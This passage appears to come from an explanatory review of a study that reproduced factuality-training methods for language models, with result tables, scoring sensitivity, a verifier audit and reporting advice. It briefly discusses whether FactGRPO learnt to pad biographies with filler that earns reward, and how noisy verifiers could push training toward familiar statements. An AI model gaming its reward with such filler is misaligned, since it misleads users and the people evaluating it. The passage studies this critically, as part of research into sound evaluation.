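| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
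| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 4.9% | 0% | 17.0% |

Only two of the improvements were statistically significant. One was FAITH's gain in precision on biographies, which was significant only for relevant claims. FAITH had the highest precision there, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20 for relevant claims, which is no longer significant if K is 23 instead of 20.

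On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, FactGRPO got 18 more right than the base model but 380 more wrong, because it declined far fewer. It also scored about 18 points lower on TruthfulQA.

Those changes were present before reinforcement learning began. After imitation alone, the FactGRPO model declined 41.6% of SimpleQA questions and got 23.6% right on TruthfulQA. Its F1@20 on biographies, counting all claims, was 0.370 for the base model, 0.394 after imitation and 0.384 after reinforcement learning. The reward may therefore have contributed nothing to the one significant gain that isn't an artefact of tiny answers.

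The other methods show the same pattern. The training stage after imitation changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between online and offline training matters little, but the runs may have been too weak to show a difference. FLAME's answers scored lower than the base model's on FLAME's own length-adjusted reward, and KnowRL's answers scored almost the same as the base model's on KnowRL's reward. Training that doesn't raise a method's own reward can't show what a higher reward would do.

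This also weakens the study's evidence that FactGRPO learnt to add filler. Filler certainly earns reward, and 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained some, but that is the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that write at length. On AlpacaFact, about 25% of FactGRPO's supported claims were irrelevant, compared with 20% for the base model, so any increase was small.

### The same answers with different scores

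Changes in scoring often had a bigger effect than training.

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Credit only relevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on AlpacaFact, for models that write at length |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points for the same models |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The base model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
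| Exclude answers without claims | FAITH's precision on AlpacaFact rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |
| Use a different judge for short answers | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |
| Use a newer version of the LongFact questions | F1@100 shifts by about 19 points |

K varied so much because it depended on which models the team scored together. A group that included five FAITH variants gave a K of 5, while a single model scored alone gave 29. The five models that wrote at length ranked in the same order at every K tested on biographies. A poor choice of K therefore distorted this comparison less than it would distort a comparison between papers that use different values.

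The models' ranking depended on the evidence source. FLAME and FactGRPO had slightly lower precision than the base model when claims were checked with web search, but higher precision when they were checked against Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's advantage was statistically significant. Wikipedia articles omit many true facts about their subjects, and they supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, so Wikipedia isn't necessarily the better source.

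Scores vary even with the same settings. When the team ran the extractor twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

### How often the verifier is wrong

Two members of the team checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They judged that 24 were not claims. Where the two checkers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

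"Right" here means consistent with the retrieved search results, because the annotators used only those and not their own knowledge. So in about a third of the rejections, the search had found support for the claim and the verifier still rejected it. Some of these cases were probably difficult, since the two annotators agreed on only 78% of claims.

To see how this affects training, suppose that the same error rates apply to the base model's biographies, where the verifier accepts about 35% of claims. The share that the evidence really supports is then

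0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57

The verifier would accept about 60% of the supported claims and 2% of the unsupported ones. These figures are rough because the audit sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the calculation leaves out disagreements.

The damage depends on the reward:

- **Factual precision:** If the verifier's mistakes are random, the score falls but the same claims remain worth making, because a claim that is more likely to be supported is still more likely to pass. The differences between answers shrink to a little over half their true size, so chance has more influence on which answer wins.
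- **Point-counting:** With a penalty of 1, the confidence needed to add a claim rises from 50% to about 83%. With a penalty of 3, a claim needs a 75% chance of passing, but even a certain one has only a 60% chance. The best answer is then an empty one.
- **All-or-nothing:** An answer with ten supported claims would pass only about 0.6% of the time.

Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their all-or-nothing reward as a less noisy training signal than a continuous one. That may be true with their verifier, which fails an answer only if it finds a contradiction, but it would not be true with the verifier in this audit.

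The mistakes are unlikely to be random, because a verifier probably recognises a widely repeated fact more easily than an obscure one that appears once in different words. Training would then favour familiar statements even when the model could also state less familiar facts correctly. The audit didn't test this.

The relevance labels have a similar weakness. They were correct for 99% of the claims marked relevant but only 55% of those marked irrelevant, so the measured drops in precision after relevance filtering are probably overestimates. A reward that used these labels would also penalize many useful claims.

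### How much do the failed reproductions show?

The common tests could detect a gain of 0.017 in F1@20, so they would have detected anything close to FactGRPO's published precision gain of about 20 points. These runs clearly produced no gain near that size. It is still unknown whether full training would produce one, since the team used adapters, one small model and one run per method.

FLAME was at a particular disadvantage in the common tests. It is supposed to train a model to imitate its own answers to factual questions, but the answers used in these tests came from Llama-2-70B, a much larger model.

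Amatya and colleagues contacted all five groups about differences between their papers and the released code or data. Only FAITH's developers had replied by the time the study came out. They supplied missing data for the revision step and confirmed that they had lost its Llama 3 configuration.

*Only Say What You Know* provides another outside test of a reward very close to FactGRPO's. The table shows averages over five tests.

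| Model | Precision, before | Precision, after | Recall, before | Recall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 79.9% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Precision again hardly changed. The Llama models said more, and their recall rose by 10 and 13 points, whereas supported claims fell in Amatya and colleagues' FactGRPO run. On Factory-Hard, however, Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4% while its precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%.

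This wasn't an exact reproduction either, because the training questions were different and the Llama models had an extra reasoning stage, as in the paper's Binary RAR runs. Still, two outside groups have tried this kind of reward, and neither came close to the published gain in precision.

### What should a report include?

Amatya and colleagues recommend that researchers use a common evaluation and scores that account for relevance, report claim counts and abstention rates, and release code that matches the paper. For long answers, researchers should report the numbers of supported and unsupported claims alongside precision, and say how they scored answers with no claims. For short questions, they should report right, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions.

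Researchers should also report a win rate for the same answers. The common tests didn't include one, so they can't show whether any of the five methods made answers more or less useful overall. Researchers should also have a person check relevance labels before the labels affect a score, and fix K and the evidence source before comparing models.

Results for the imitation stage alone would show how much the reward contributed. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether a gain of one or two points is larger than chance variation.
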